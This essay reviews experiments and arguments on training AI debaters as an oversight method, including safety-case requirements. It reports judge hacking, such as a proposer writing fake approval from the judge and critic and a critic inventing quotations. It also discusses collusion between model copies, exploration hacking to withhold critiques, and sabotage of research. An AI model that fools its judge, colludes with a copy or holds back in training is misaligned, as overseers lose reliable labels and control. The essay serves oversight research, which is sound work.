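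Elasky and colleagues deliberately excluded such disputes by telling debaters and judges in the prompts that "any reasonable interpretation of the problem should be considered correct". That rule is fair in a programming contest, but if judges applied it to whether an output is acceptable, they would resolve every arguable case in the proposer's favour.

Ambiguous instructions had caused problems for debate in the team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming tasks. Judges accepted 90% of the failing solutions with debate and 30% when they saw only the solution. One task asked for a series as long as the number of days in a range that included both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters produced ten entries and the judge agreed, but the hidden test required nine. The team reviewed all 1,140 tasks and found 552 with ambiguous instructions. They rewrote the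 instructions or tests for 768 tasks and dropped four because two fair readings led to opposite verdicts. A developer can't rewrite or drop contested cases this way, since some are contested precisely because the rule has two fair readings.

The safety experiments come closer to this problem because their labels came from people's judgements, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge are partly subjective. Their system chooses five aspects of safety before each debate begins, and neither the critic nor the defender can challenge that choice. When reviewers' scores differed, the majority decided the final label. The experiment can therefore show that debate brings a model's verdicts closer to those of most reviewers, but not whether debate helps when reviewers agree on the facts and disagree on the rule.

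None of these experiments scores such cases separately, so debate's value for them is untested. A test would need a measure other than agreement with an answer key. Researchers could, for example, give several panels the full facts of a case and a debate about the rule, then see whether these panels agree with one another more often than panels given only the facts. Agreement alone wouldn't be enough, since a persuasive debater could lead every panel to the same bad reading of the rule.

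## Experiments that train the debaters

In the experiments described so far, a mistake by the judge affected only one verdict. When verdicts are used as rewards in training, a mistake can also affect later debates, because a model that happens on a phrase the judge finds convincing will use it more often. Over thousands of attempts, the model is likely to find more of the judge's errors and learn to exploit them.

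Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and the model solves 60% of its problems. The judge then accepts 66% of the model's solutions. If adding the sentence "I have confirmed this by a second method" raises the acceptance rate for wrong solutions to 80%, the judge accepts 86% overall. Without this trick, the model would have to solve 93% of its problems to reach that rate. The trick also makes real improvement less rewarding, because turning a wrong solution into a right one now raises the chance of acceptance by only 10 percentage points instead of 60.

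A model may turn to such tricks more readily when it cannot do the task. Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that training on human approval can teach language models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) re-examines that experiment. In the part about stories, 86% to 88% of the examples did not include enough of the story to determine the answer, so the model could learn to sound right without being able to learn to answer correctly. With a newer model and some corrections to one version of the set-up, the effect disappeared, although the model still learned very little.

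### Early attempts with hidden stories

In 2023, Anthropic trained copies of its Claude 2 model to debate. Two copies each wrote one argument about a story that the judge could not read, without seeing the other's argument. Training made the debaters better at winning. Anthropic also trained the judge on the right answers, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. However, stronger debaters did not make the judge clearly more accurate.

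A year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did find that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy, by 4 percentage points. They trained a small Llama model to persuade a fixed judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Consultancy training made the consultant more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

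Averaged over the course of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with assigned consultancy, 75% with double consultancy and 77% with debate. Rebuttals seem to have contributed little, since the judge did just as well with single-turn debates. But training against an opponent changed what the models learned. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on the training judge.

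In both experiments, the researchers assigned each debater an answer. They could measure whether the judge chose well, but not whether training made the model itself answer better.

### One Gemini model in both roles

In their August 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues used competition mathematics to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which played both proposer and critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

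The proposer and the critic are each rewarded by their share of the judge's eight votes. A critique that wins the critic five votes instead of three therefore raises the critic's reward from 0.375 to 0.625, whether or not the critique is true.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a lone proposer on the same judge's votes, with no critic. This is close to open consultancy, except that the judge asks no questions. They also trained a model on whether its final answers were correct, to estimate the best result that a judge's rewards could produce. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

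On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% for the lone proposer, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true labels. Debate therefore closed almost half of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Debate's lead of two points is small, and the paper's 99.9% probability that debate is better overstates the certainty. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. It also combines four debate runs, which had different word limits or prompts, and compares them with three runs of the lone proposer.

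The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who has no true labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. The lone proposer's accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Training with debate was slower, partly because half of each batch trained the critic and partly because the two roles needed smaller updates to remain stable.

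Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. If a judge accepts A correct and B wrong solutions, and rejects C correct and D wrong ones, then

MCC = (A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D))

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the proposer then learns to get 25 of the 30 wrong ones accepted, the acceptance rate rises from 75% to 90%, but the coefficient falls to 0.15. The lone proposer's rewards similarly rose while the coefficient declined. With debate, the coefficient stayed level for much longer.

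### What the two models learned

The lone proposer learned to include verdicts on its own work in its solutions, written as if by the judge or a critic. About nine in ten of its solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of a pile, in order, at various times of day. A secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and has typed letter 8 by lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always came next, which left 2⁷, or 128, possibilities for the first seven letters. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may deliver it later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The proposer's solution included approving thoughts it had made up for a judge and for "Bob", the critic's name in these experiments,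 such as "Bob can't find flaws." The real judge went through the same reasoning and accepted the solution.

The judge also became less careful as the lone proposer's training went on. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Tricks like these carry over easily to new problems. When trained with true labels, the model earned much higher rewards on its training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when it was trained with a judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, training on even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could make the model behave worse on many others.

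With debate, the proposer still took shortcuts but did not use the same tricks. The critic learned to look for steps that the proposer had skipped or not justified. In one debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. It worked out a lower bound for one quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that, at this bound, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked the claim and rightly rejected the answer.

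The critic also learned to quibble, for example over whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers. This won it a few votes but seldom a majority. It was prompted to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way when prompted to make the strongest case against the proposer. The rewards had overridden the instructions, as they also did when the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers.

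Kenton and colleagues also looked for the cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had worried about by having proposers debate critics from earlier and later in training. Both roles had mostly stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and there was no clear sign of a cycle.

### Why the critiques needed a word limit

In early trials with no length limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won almost every debate, and accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work that the critic benefits from going second. It can choose its attack after reading the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack.

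They therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy held up.

A word limit may also keep out a good objection. The critic in the tolerance case could explain the problem with line 41 in a couple of sentences, but explaining a bug that depends on several files might take more than 100 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players, and they want a restraint that leaves more room for explanation.

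The experiments also tested two ways of helping the judge without a critic. Showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better led to judge hacking even faster. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and performance then fell quickly.

### A rebuttal for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues tested whether more debate could make up for a weaker judge. They switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdict to fewer than fifty words, which left it able to solve few problems by itself. This judge performed best when the proposer could rebut the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with the proposer alone. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, it came close to the accuracy the standard judge had achieved with a single critique. Adding a rebuttal did not help the standard judge.

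The transcripts are less encouraging. When the proposer had no chance to reply, the critic made up quotations from its solution and falsely accused it of misreading the problem. Allowing a rebuttal led the proposer to write in capital letters and make accusations of its own. But a rebuttal can also expose a bluff. In one debate, the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative without saying what was wrong with it. The proposer explained why the derivative was correct, and the judge correctly accepted the solution.

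That may be why rebuttals helped here, although they made no difference in most experiments without training. An untrained critic usually bluffs too little for a rebuttal to expose much, but a critic trained against a weak judge learns to rely on bluffing.

### A critic that condemned correct work

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the proposer improved while the judge got worse. Wells and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. With their weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, debate improved the proposer's accuracy more than training without a critic did. But in the longer version of the game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

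The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms, for example by calling it an incomplete proof. In the longer version, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and attack in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same approach also swayed a judge as capable as the debaters, though more slowly and to a lesser extent.

A proposer can improve under a judge that rejects most of its correct work, because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a correct solution wins two of eight votes and a wrong one wins none. The judge rejects both by majority, but the correct solution still scores 0.25 higher, so training makes solutions like it more likely. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, also says that the proposer can improve as long as the judge's scores are informative on average, even if its verdicts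 don't become more accurate.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the models and the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most MATH problems and judge solutions to them, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, so the models had more to learn about mathematics in both roles.

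The rules also differed. In the longer game, Wells and colleagues let the critic speak last, while Kenton and colleagues let the proposer speak last. This can't be the whole explanation, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment and the judge still performed well. Their word limit seems at least as important, since their judge failed without it. But nobody has varied these features one at a time, and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single run of each method.

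### Whether the critic has to train

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute in 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker judge scored the resulting debates. The team could then imitate training by choosing the outputs that did best for each player. For each problem, this still took more than 50,000 calls to the debater model and cost about $500.

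The method is called best-of-N selection. Rank N outputs from the lowest score to the highest, draw n of them at random (an output can come up more than once), and keep the best. The output with rank k is then chosen with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one has an 18% chance of being selected with ten draws, compared with 2% with a single draw. Increasing the number of draws, n, optimizes the proposer more strongly for the judge's approval.

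A critic can change which solution the judge scores higher. Suppose the judge gives one solution 0.9 and another 0.7 when it reads them without critiques. After reading a critique of each, it gives them 0.3 and 0.6, so the second solution is now selected instead of the first.

On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the proportion of correct solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Rebuttals also helped on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but did harm on formal proofs in the programming language Lean, where the proposer gained more from extra room to think. The main results cover only 28 problems, though 30 others chosen at random showed similar trends.

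An ordinary critique improved accuracy about as much as one selected because the judge found it most damaging to the proposer. A follow-up comment under the post suggests that extra critiques help mainly when the judge's scores are averaged over them, which reduces noise.

One example shows why a more persuasive critique may be no more reliable. The task was to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from one sample. In the critique that convinced the judge, the critic tested the formula on a network with a centre and two ends, where it gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the right answer is 5. From the centre, it takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. The formula was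 wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but did so because of a false calculation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary trials that a fixed critic was no better than none, and concluded that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The difference may arise because best-of-N selection treats each problem separately. It can choose a solution that happens to flatter the judge, but it can't discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. A proposer in a long training run can discover such tricks and learn what a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning, and that stronger selection might show a benefit from a better critic.

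### Prover-estimator debate breaks down

The protocols with the strongest theoretical guarantees have been tested much less. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, in which an estimator assigns a probability to each of the prover's smaller claims. Both players started as copies of a Llama model with only one billion parameters and were then trained separately on questions about stories. Larger models judged the smaller claims.

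If the estimator assigns probability p to a claim, its penalty is (1 − p)² when the claim is true and p² when it is false. Always answering 0.5 therefore gives a penalty of 0.25 per claim. The estimator's penalties fluctuated during training but did not steadily improve, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate by a three-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimates were all close to 0.5. An eight-billion-parameter version, which took four days to train, did no better.

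Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory without giving models a usable signal to learn from. They call the failure structural, but also list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts isn't yet playing the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed. Guan and Hou accept that their results do not refute the theory, but the results do suggest that someone would need to teach the models to break claims down and estimate probabilities before the game's rewards could have much effect.

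### Better answers and unreliable labels

After training, Kenton and colleagues keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney, who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. They accept a critic that lies, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

Judging whether an agent's edit is acceptable is a different purpose from training a proposer, because the edit already exists and the developer needs the verdict itself. A critic that attacks everything may be good for training but bad for labelling.

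Suppose 60 of 100 contested edits are acceptable. A judge who hears such a critic might accept 15 of the acceptable edits and one of the 40 unacceptable ones. An acceptance would be good evidence, since 15 of the 16 accepted edits are acceptable. But the judge rejects 84 edits, and only 39 of those, or 46%, are unacceptable. The chance that an edit was unacceptable was already 40% before the debate, so the developer learns very little from a rejection. If the developer used these labels as penalties, the agent might learn never to change a tolerance, even when the old one was a mistake.

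A developer could not detect the problem from the proposer's progress and would have to test the judge during training on cases with known answers.

Another experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that some of what a critic can detect doesn't affect the judge's verdict. They trained a critic using true labels and kept the proposer fixed. When they rewarded the critic for its own assessment of each solution, it learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too unlikely to change its verdict. Training the critic to label solutions itself might avoid this difficulty but would require true labels, which contested cases lack.

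Kenton and colleagues see a use for debate after training, as an occasional check on a model's behaviour. They recommend first training the model on debate, before it becomes misaligned enough to collude with its copy.

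## The argument over debaters that share an unintended goal

Kenton and colleagues' advice to start debate training early responds to an old objection. If a model has an unintended goal, its copy has the same goal. The theorems assume that both debaters try to win, but a critic may prioritize another goal. Two copies might then collude to pursue their shared goal, for example by not mentioning a known flaw.

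### Why a critic might keep quiet

Suppose a coding agent has the unintended goal of making tests pass, and a copy of it, playing the critic in the tolerance case, never mentions line 41. How the developer should respond depends on the copies' goals and what they have detected.

The copies may want only to win the present debate. Sharing that goal is mostly harmless because each copy wants itself to win, so they still oppose each other. Such a critic would leave out the problem in line 41 only if it hadn't noticed it or thought another objection would be more likely to persuade the judge.

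Even these copies could cooperate if there were a way for both to win. A comment under *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post by the researcher Vojtech Kovarik, describes a hypothetical case in which two debaters each want a high voltage in their own wire. The judge rewards the winner with a one-volt pulse, but both debaters would get a higher voltage by persuading the judge to connect their wires to a high-voltage supply. Kovarik replies that any advanced AI might tamper with its reward, so developers have to solve that problem whether or not they use debate.

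In this respect copies are safer than two different models. Training might teach one model to want the judge's finger on a button and its opponent to want no current to flow under the button. Both get what they want if the judge cuts the wire and then presses the button. Two debaters with exactly opposite goals can also make a deal if their beliefs differ. For example, one may help the other get a sweet because it believes the sweet is poisoned. Copies start with the same goals and beliefs, which Kovarik thinks removes most of these cases, though not any in which the copies diverge during the debate.

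The copies may instead have a goal beyond the debate. For example, the agent's goal might be to keep making tests pass, and it might know that a verdict against its edit will become a penalty in training. Both copies would then prefer that the judge accept the edit, so the critic can notice line 41 and complain about a badly named variable rather than report it.

The copies may instead share a blind spot without hiding anything. If neither notices that rounding every month matters, even an honest critic won't tell the judge about it. Elasky and colleagues' experiments showed that critics already miss flaws in this way. A critic from a different model family might help. If each model misses a quarter of the flaws and their misses are independent, both miss only about 6% of them, but the second critic adds nothing if it misses the same flaws as the first.

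The argument about collusion concerns a critic that notices a flaw and hides it. The judge can't tell this critic from one that missed the flaw.

### When silence pays

Let winning the debate be worth 1 to the critic, and let an unacceptable output passing be worth v to both copies. If the critic exposes the flaw, it wins 80% of the time. If it stays silent and raises some weaker objection, it wins 20% of the time. The output passes whenever the critic loses. The critic's two options are then worth

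expose the flaw: 0.8 + 0.2v

stay silent: 0.2 + 0.8v

Exposing the flaw is better for the critic when v is below 1. The threshold would be the same with other percentages, as long as exposing the flaw makes a win more likely. The critic can't both win and see the output accepted, so it pursues whichever it values more.

For a single debate, v may well be small, because one label among thousands hardly changes a model. Suppose the copies value the survival of their goal as much as 1,000 wins, and 10,000 equally important labels will decide whether it survives. Each label is then worth 0.1 wins, so the critic exposes the flaw. If every critic reasons this way, they expose the flaws in all 10,000 debates and lose the goal, although together they would have preferred to keep it.

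Copies might not reason one debate at a time, however. A copy may realise that the others will decide as it does, so that its real choice is between exposing flaws everywhere and staying silent everywhere. It may also count the proposer's wins as its own. One of the two copies wins every debate, so the combined value is

expose the flaw: 1 + 0.2v

stay silent: 1 + 0.8v

(This counts the passing output once. Counting it once for each copy would double v and change nothing else.) Silence is now better for any v above zero, so how much the copies care about their goal matters less than whether each treats its choice as separate from the other's.

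Marie Buhl and colleagues mention this kind of reasoning in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* as one way their own argument could fail. Separate runs of a system might coordinate "acausally", meaning that each predicts what the others will do from the fact that they are the same model. Cutting off communication between the runs would not prevent this, because it requires no messages.

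### What training does to a silent critic

So far this concerns what the copies would choose. Training adjusts the model according to its rewards, and v isn't part of the reward.

With constant-sum rewards, a critic that stays silent about flawed outputs earns 0.2 on average and the proposer earns 0.8. If the critic exposes the flaws, the critic earns 0.8 and the proposer earns 0.2. The average over both roles is 0.5 either way, so a policy that chose for both roles would lose no reward by colluding. A developer who watched only the average reward would not notice the collusion.

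But training compares each critique with other critiques. Suppose the model writes eight critiques of the edit. Seven don't mention line 41 and earn 0.2 each, and one does and earns 0.8. The average is 0.275, so the critique that exposes the flaw scores 0.525 above average and the others score 0.075 below. The update makes that critique more likely and the others less likely. The proposer's loss doesn't cancel this, because training compares the proposer's outputs only with one another. Self-play therefore pushes the critic towards exposing flaws, even if the copies' shared goal favours collusion. The model might keep its unintended goal in other work, but a developer who needs labels would still have a critic that points out flaws.

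All of this depends on the model occasionally writing a critique that exposes the flaw. Suppose each training step includes 8,000 critiques of flawed outputs, and one in a thousand exposes the flaw. An average step has eight critiques that expose it, and about one step in 3,000 has none. If the share of critiques that expose the flaw doubled after every step with at least one, it would reach about half after nine such steps.

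If the rate is one in a billion, the first exposure takes 125,000 steps on average. In a run of 1,000 steps, the chance of even one exposure is under 1%. The reward for exposing a flaw is as large as before, but training can't reinforce the behavior when no exposure occurs.

A rate that low would need some explanation, because a capable model that has noticed a flaw and been told to attack the output would normally mention the flaw fairly often. But the critic reasons privately before it writes, and that reasoning might reliably lead it to leave out line 41. This would be exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training never rewards it. Buhl and colleagues give the example of debaters that fail to use good counterarguments to keep people from learning about them. A blind spot can make exposures just as rare without any intention to hide the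 flaw.

A developer could try to get the missing examples from a different model, provided that model can find the flaw. Suppose it writes 1% of the 8,000 critiques and exposes the flaw one time in ten. Its 80 critiques would include about eight exposures, as many as the critic would have produced at a rate of one in a thousand. But reinforcement learning methods often give less weight to text that the model in training would almost never write, which could cancel most of the benefit. The developer might therefore have to train the critic to imitate those critiques first.

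Irving described a more general picture to 80,000 Hours in 2026, in which the starting point matters for a similar reason. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour may move closer to it as it helps to supervise its own training, while one that starts elsewhere may settle into bad behaviour. Irving hopes that training can at least be path-dependent in this way, because with some methods there may be no good behaviour for the model to settle into. In the example above, a critic soon improves if it exposes one flaw in a thousand, but doesn't improve if it exposes only one in a billion.

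The proposer may get worse in the meantime. Irving points out that a Go program trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, picks up bad habits and then loses badly to strong players. A critic that never mentions rounding errors is a similarly weak opponent, so a proposer trained against it could learn to leave more of them in its code.

### How far two copies can be trusted to disagree

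Irving does not claim that debate is ready for systems far more capable than people. Discussing scalable oversight, or ways to supervise such systems, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." Irving thinks obfuscated arguments still have no good solution, and today's models can keep up an adversarial exchange for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines. Experiments on them may therefore not show what happens between much stronger debaters. Irving argues for continuing the work because theory and small experiments can show which training methods fail and which work, and developers could then choose between them.

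Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic than Irving. The two debated scalable oversight at a conference in August 2026. According to gustaf (2026) in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky expected that current human institutions would be unable to align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view could accept everything Irving says about the value of theory and still doubt that anyone will find a working method and apply it correctly in time.

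Yudkowsky's argument about collusion is simpler. Suppose that twenty systems, all much more intelligent than their designers, could each get a better outcome by cooperating than by opposing one another. The designers have set up the systems to oppose one another and are relying on none of them finding a way round this, but the systems are better than the designers at finding one. They may not even need a secret code, because each could predict how the others will behave and cooperate with those that seem likely to cooperate in return.

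Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks people have been too quick to assume that AI systems would collude. In Drexler's view, collusion becomes harder as the number of participants grows and as they differ more in knowledge, aims and roles. It is also harder if they can't communicate freely, or if a single defector can spoil the plan. Developers control most of these conditions. Drexler asks for an explicit argument that collusion would survive all of them, and doesn't think that pointing to the systems' intelligence is enough.

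Debate between copies meets few of Drexler's conditions. The two participants have the same weights and knowledge, and self-play gives them thousands of rounds to settle into a pattern. Its main advantage is that the plan fails if even one critic speaks up. Drexler would often prefer a critic that isn't a copy of the proposer, and would treat several copies as a single source of information for some purposes.

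Some of Drexler's precautions could still work with copies. Developers can limit what the copies can tell each other, which prevents any plan that relies on new shared information. They can also restart a copy from a saved state, change something about its situation, and see whether its answer changes. In the tolerance case, they might tell one run of the critic that the verdict will be used in training and another that it won't. If only the second run mentions line 41, the developer has evidence that the critic's answer depends on whether it expects the verdict to be used in training. A sufficiently capable critic might recognise the test, but it would have to recognise every such test to avoid detection.

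Yudkowsky accepts that developers could probably build weaker systems that don't cooperate with one another, but he questions what developers would do with them, since somebody may build stronger systems a few months later. Drexler answers that the weaker systems could do much limited work, such as engineering, planning and testing defences, which would leave the stronger systems less able to do harm.

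A developer with many contested edits to judge needs much less than protection from a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's concession matters more here than the argument about the twenty systems. That argument also concerns what the systems would choose to do. Unless they can interfere with training itself, copies that prefer to collude would still have to withhold the critique that exposes the flaw across many thousands of samples, because training will reinforce the critique whenever one of them gives it. This would be hard for a model that only sometimes reasons about its own training. It would be easier for the systems Yudkowsky has in mind, and someone could accept Drexler's case for large, varied groups but still expect two copies of such a system to collude.

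### Keeping the rewards opposed

Kovarik argues that a developer who uses debate to find flaws must keep the game zero-sum, even though some departures look sensible, such as penalising both debaters when the judge ends up confused. In Kovarik's example, a critic sees a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out raises the critic's chance of winning by 5% but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge and so incurring the penalty.

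To fill in the numbers, say that the critic wins half the time if it leaves the flaw out. If it points the flaw out, it wins 55% of the time when the judge isn't confused. When confusion counts as a draw worth half a win, pointing out the flaw is worth

0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545

This is more than 0.5, so the critic points out the flaw. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the second term becomes zero and the value falls to 0.495. The critic then does slightly better by not mentioning the flaw, even though its goals don't extend beyond the current debate.

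A reward for agreement has a similar effect. Suppose a developer wants to discourage quibbling and gives both debaters 0.6 whenever the critic accepts the output. A critic that has noticed a flaw will mention it only if it has more than a 60% chance of convincing the judge. Agreeing also gives the pair a total reward of 1.2, compared with 1 for arguing, so they gain by colluding, whereas constant-sum rewards would leave their total unchanged. Kovarik suggests imagining the debaters as greedy and extremely clever people, and being wary of any rule that gives them a conflict of interest.

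Strictly opposed rewards give the critic a reason to attack correct work, as Wells and colleagues' critic did. A critic that is free to agree is more useful for labelling, as long as it is honest. Kovarik accepts that shared rewards may suit other uses of argument, such as helping a judge to reason, but doubts that debate is the right tool for them.

Kovarik's rule also controls only the rewards. A critic that cares more about its goal than about the verdict can still prefer to stay silent, even in a perfectly zero-sum game. Kovarik treats making debaters care only about winning as a separate problem, and the post assumes that it has been solved.

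### Looking inside the debaters

Transparency tools, which show some of what happens inside a model, might help with that problem. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) considers combining them with several training methods, including debate. In the tolerance case, a good enough tool might show that the critic had recognised the rounding on line 41 as a bug before writing a critique that left it out. The developer would then know that the critic was hiding the flaw, rather than missing it because of a shared blind spot.

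A critic that conceals what it knows could also conceal what the tool reveals about the proposer, so the judge or the developer would have to see the readings directly and understand them without the critic's help.

Hubinger thinks such checks could plausibly catch a model that has learned a stand-in for the intended goal, like the mouse that heads for the corner, but would be less likely to catch a model that is actively trying to deceive its overseer. Hubinger therefore favours making the checks part of training, so that deception never develops. If the developer waits until training is over, the model may already have learned to disguise what it is doing, and even an overseer stronger than the model may fail to notice.

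A developer might have more success testing for something simpler than deception. Hubinger suggests myopia, which here means that a model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences. A debater that cares only about the present verdict comes close to this. If a tool could confirm that a critic gave no weight to anything after the verdict, the developer would know that v was zero and that the critic had no reason to protect the proposer. Hubinger treats this as a possible line of research, and nobody has yet shown that a tool can confirm it for a capable debater.

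### A safety case with a missing piece

Buhl and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to say what a developer would have to prove. They sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, and the agent starts afresh. The danger they consider in most detail is that the agent sabotages the research.

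The argument has four steps. First, training brings the debaters close to an equilibrium, so neither could get much more reward by changing its own policy. Second, an agent trained this way gives wrong answers in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Third, debates continue while the agent is in use, and regular retraining on their results keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε. Fourth, errors at that rate are too few to cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

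The error bound holds only if the model does not deliberately underperform in training. If the critic never tries the critique that exposes line 41, the rewards may level off and training may look finished even though a much better critique was available. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. This requirement has the advantage of being fairly precise, because a developer only has to show that no untried strategy would have earned much more, without defining scheming or identifying the model's motives.

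They admit that they don't know how to get such a guarantee, and they call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to hold one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding back. But if the debaters are colluding copies, the opponent may also avoid the critique that would lower the fixed debater's reward. The reward then stays high, and the test wrongly suggests that the fixed debater wasn't holding back.

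Another idea is to see how much a model that the developer already trusts can gain from many attempts. Suppose a weaker but trusted critic exposes a certain flaw only 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 64 attempts exposes it is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 96%

If the stronger critic rarely exposes the same flaw, the developer has good reason to suspect that it is holding back. This works only for flaws that the trusted model can find, and debate is most needed for those it cannot. Buhl and colleagues also propose methods that examine the model's internals, and they strongly expect that a guarantee will need new techniques of this kind.

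Exploration helps only if the judge's rewards are mostly right, because more exploration also creates more chances for judge hacking. The safety case uses a model to simulate human judges, and this model might also collude by misrepresenting human judgement to help the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but are unsure whether an argument based on such tests will work for very capable judges.

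### Why the setting has to tolerate errors

Even with an exploration guarantee, the safety case allows for some wrong answers, so it covers only low-stakes settings. Buhl and colleagues take the definition from Paul Christiano: a setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions before the model is retrained, and T the total number of decisions. The total loss, compared with a system that always does the right thing, is then at most roughly proportional to

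ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from correcting the model as conditions change, and the second is the loss from errors that remain after training. With ρ = 1, k = 10, T = 10,000 and ε′ = 1%, the terms are 1,000 and 100. If the whole project is worth 10,000, a total loss of 1,100 may be tolerable. If a single decision can lose 10,000, the bound exceeds everything at stake, so it guarantees nothing.

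Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They then argue that effective sabotage would take several bad actions in the same run. Suppose it takes ten, a run has 1,000 actions, and each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad. The chance of ten or more bad actions in a run is then about one in nine million.

A model with an unintended goal may not spread its errors so evenly. It could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth. Its average error rate would still be one in 1,000, and it would succeed in a tenth of its runs without coordinating between them. The developer therefore needs to limit how much errors cluster as well as how common they are.

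As an extra check, the sketch requires the final paper to survive n separate debates before anyone uses it. If each debate has an independent 20% chance of missing a fault, five debates all miss it about 0.03% of the time. But the debates aren't independent if the critics share a blind spot or a reason not to report the fault, and five may then be little better than one.

### Whether labelling is low-stakes

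A developer who uses debate to label outputs for adversarial training might expect to meet the low-stakes condition easily, because a single wrong label changes the model very little and the developer can correct it later. If the judge mistakenly accepts one edit that loosens a tolerance, a few hundred correct labels on similar edits should outweigh the mistake.

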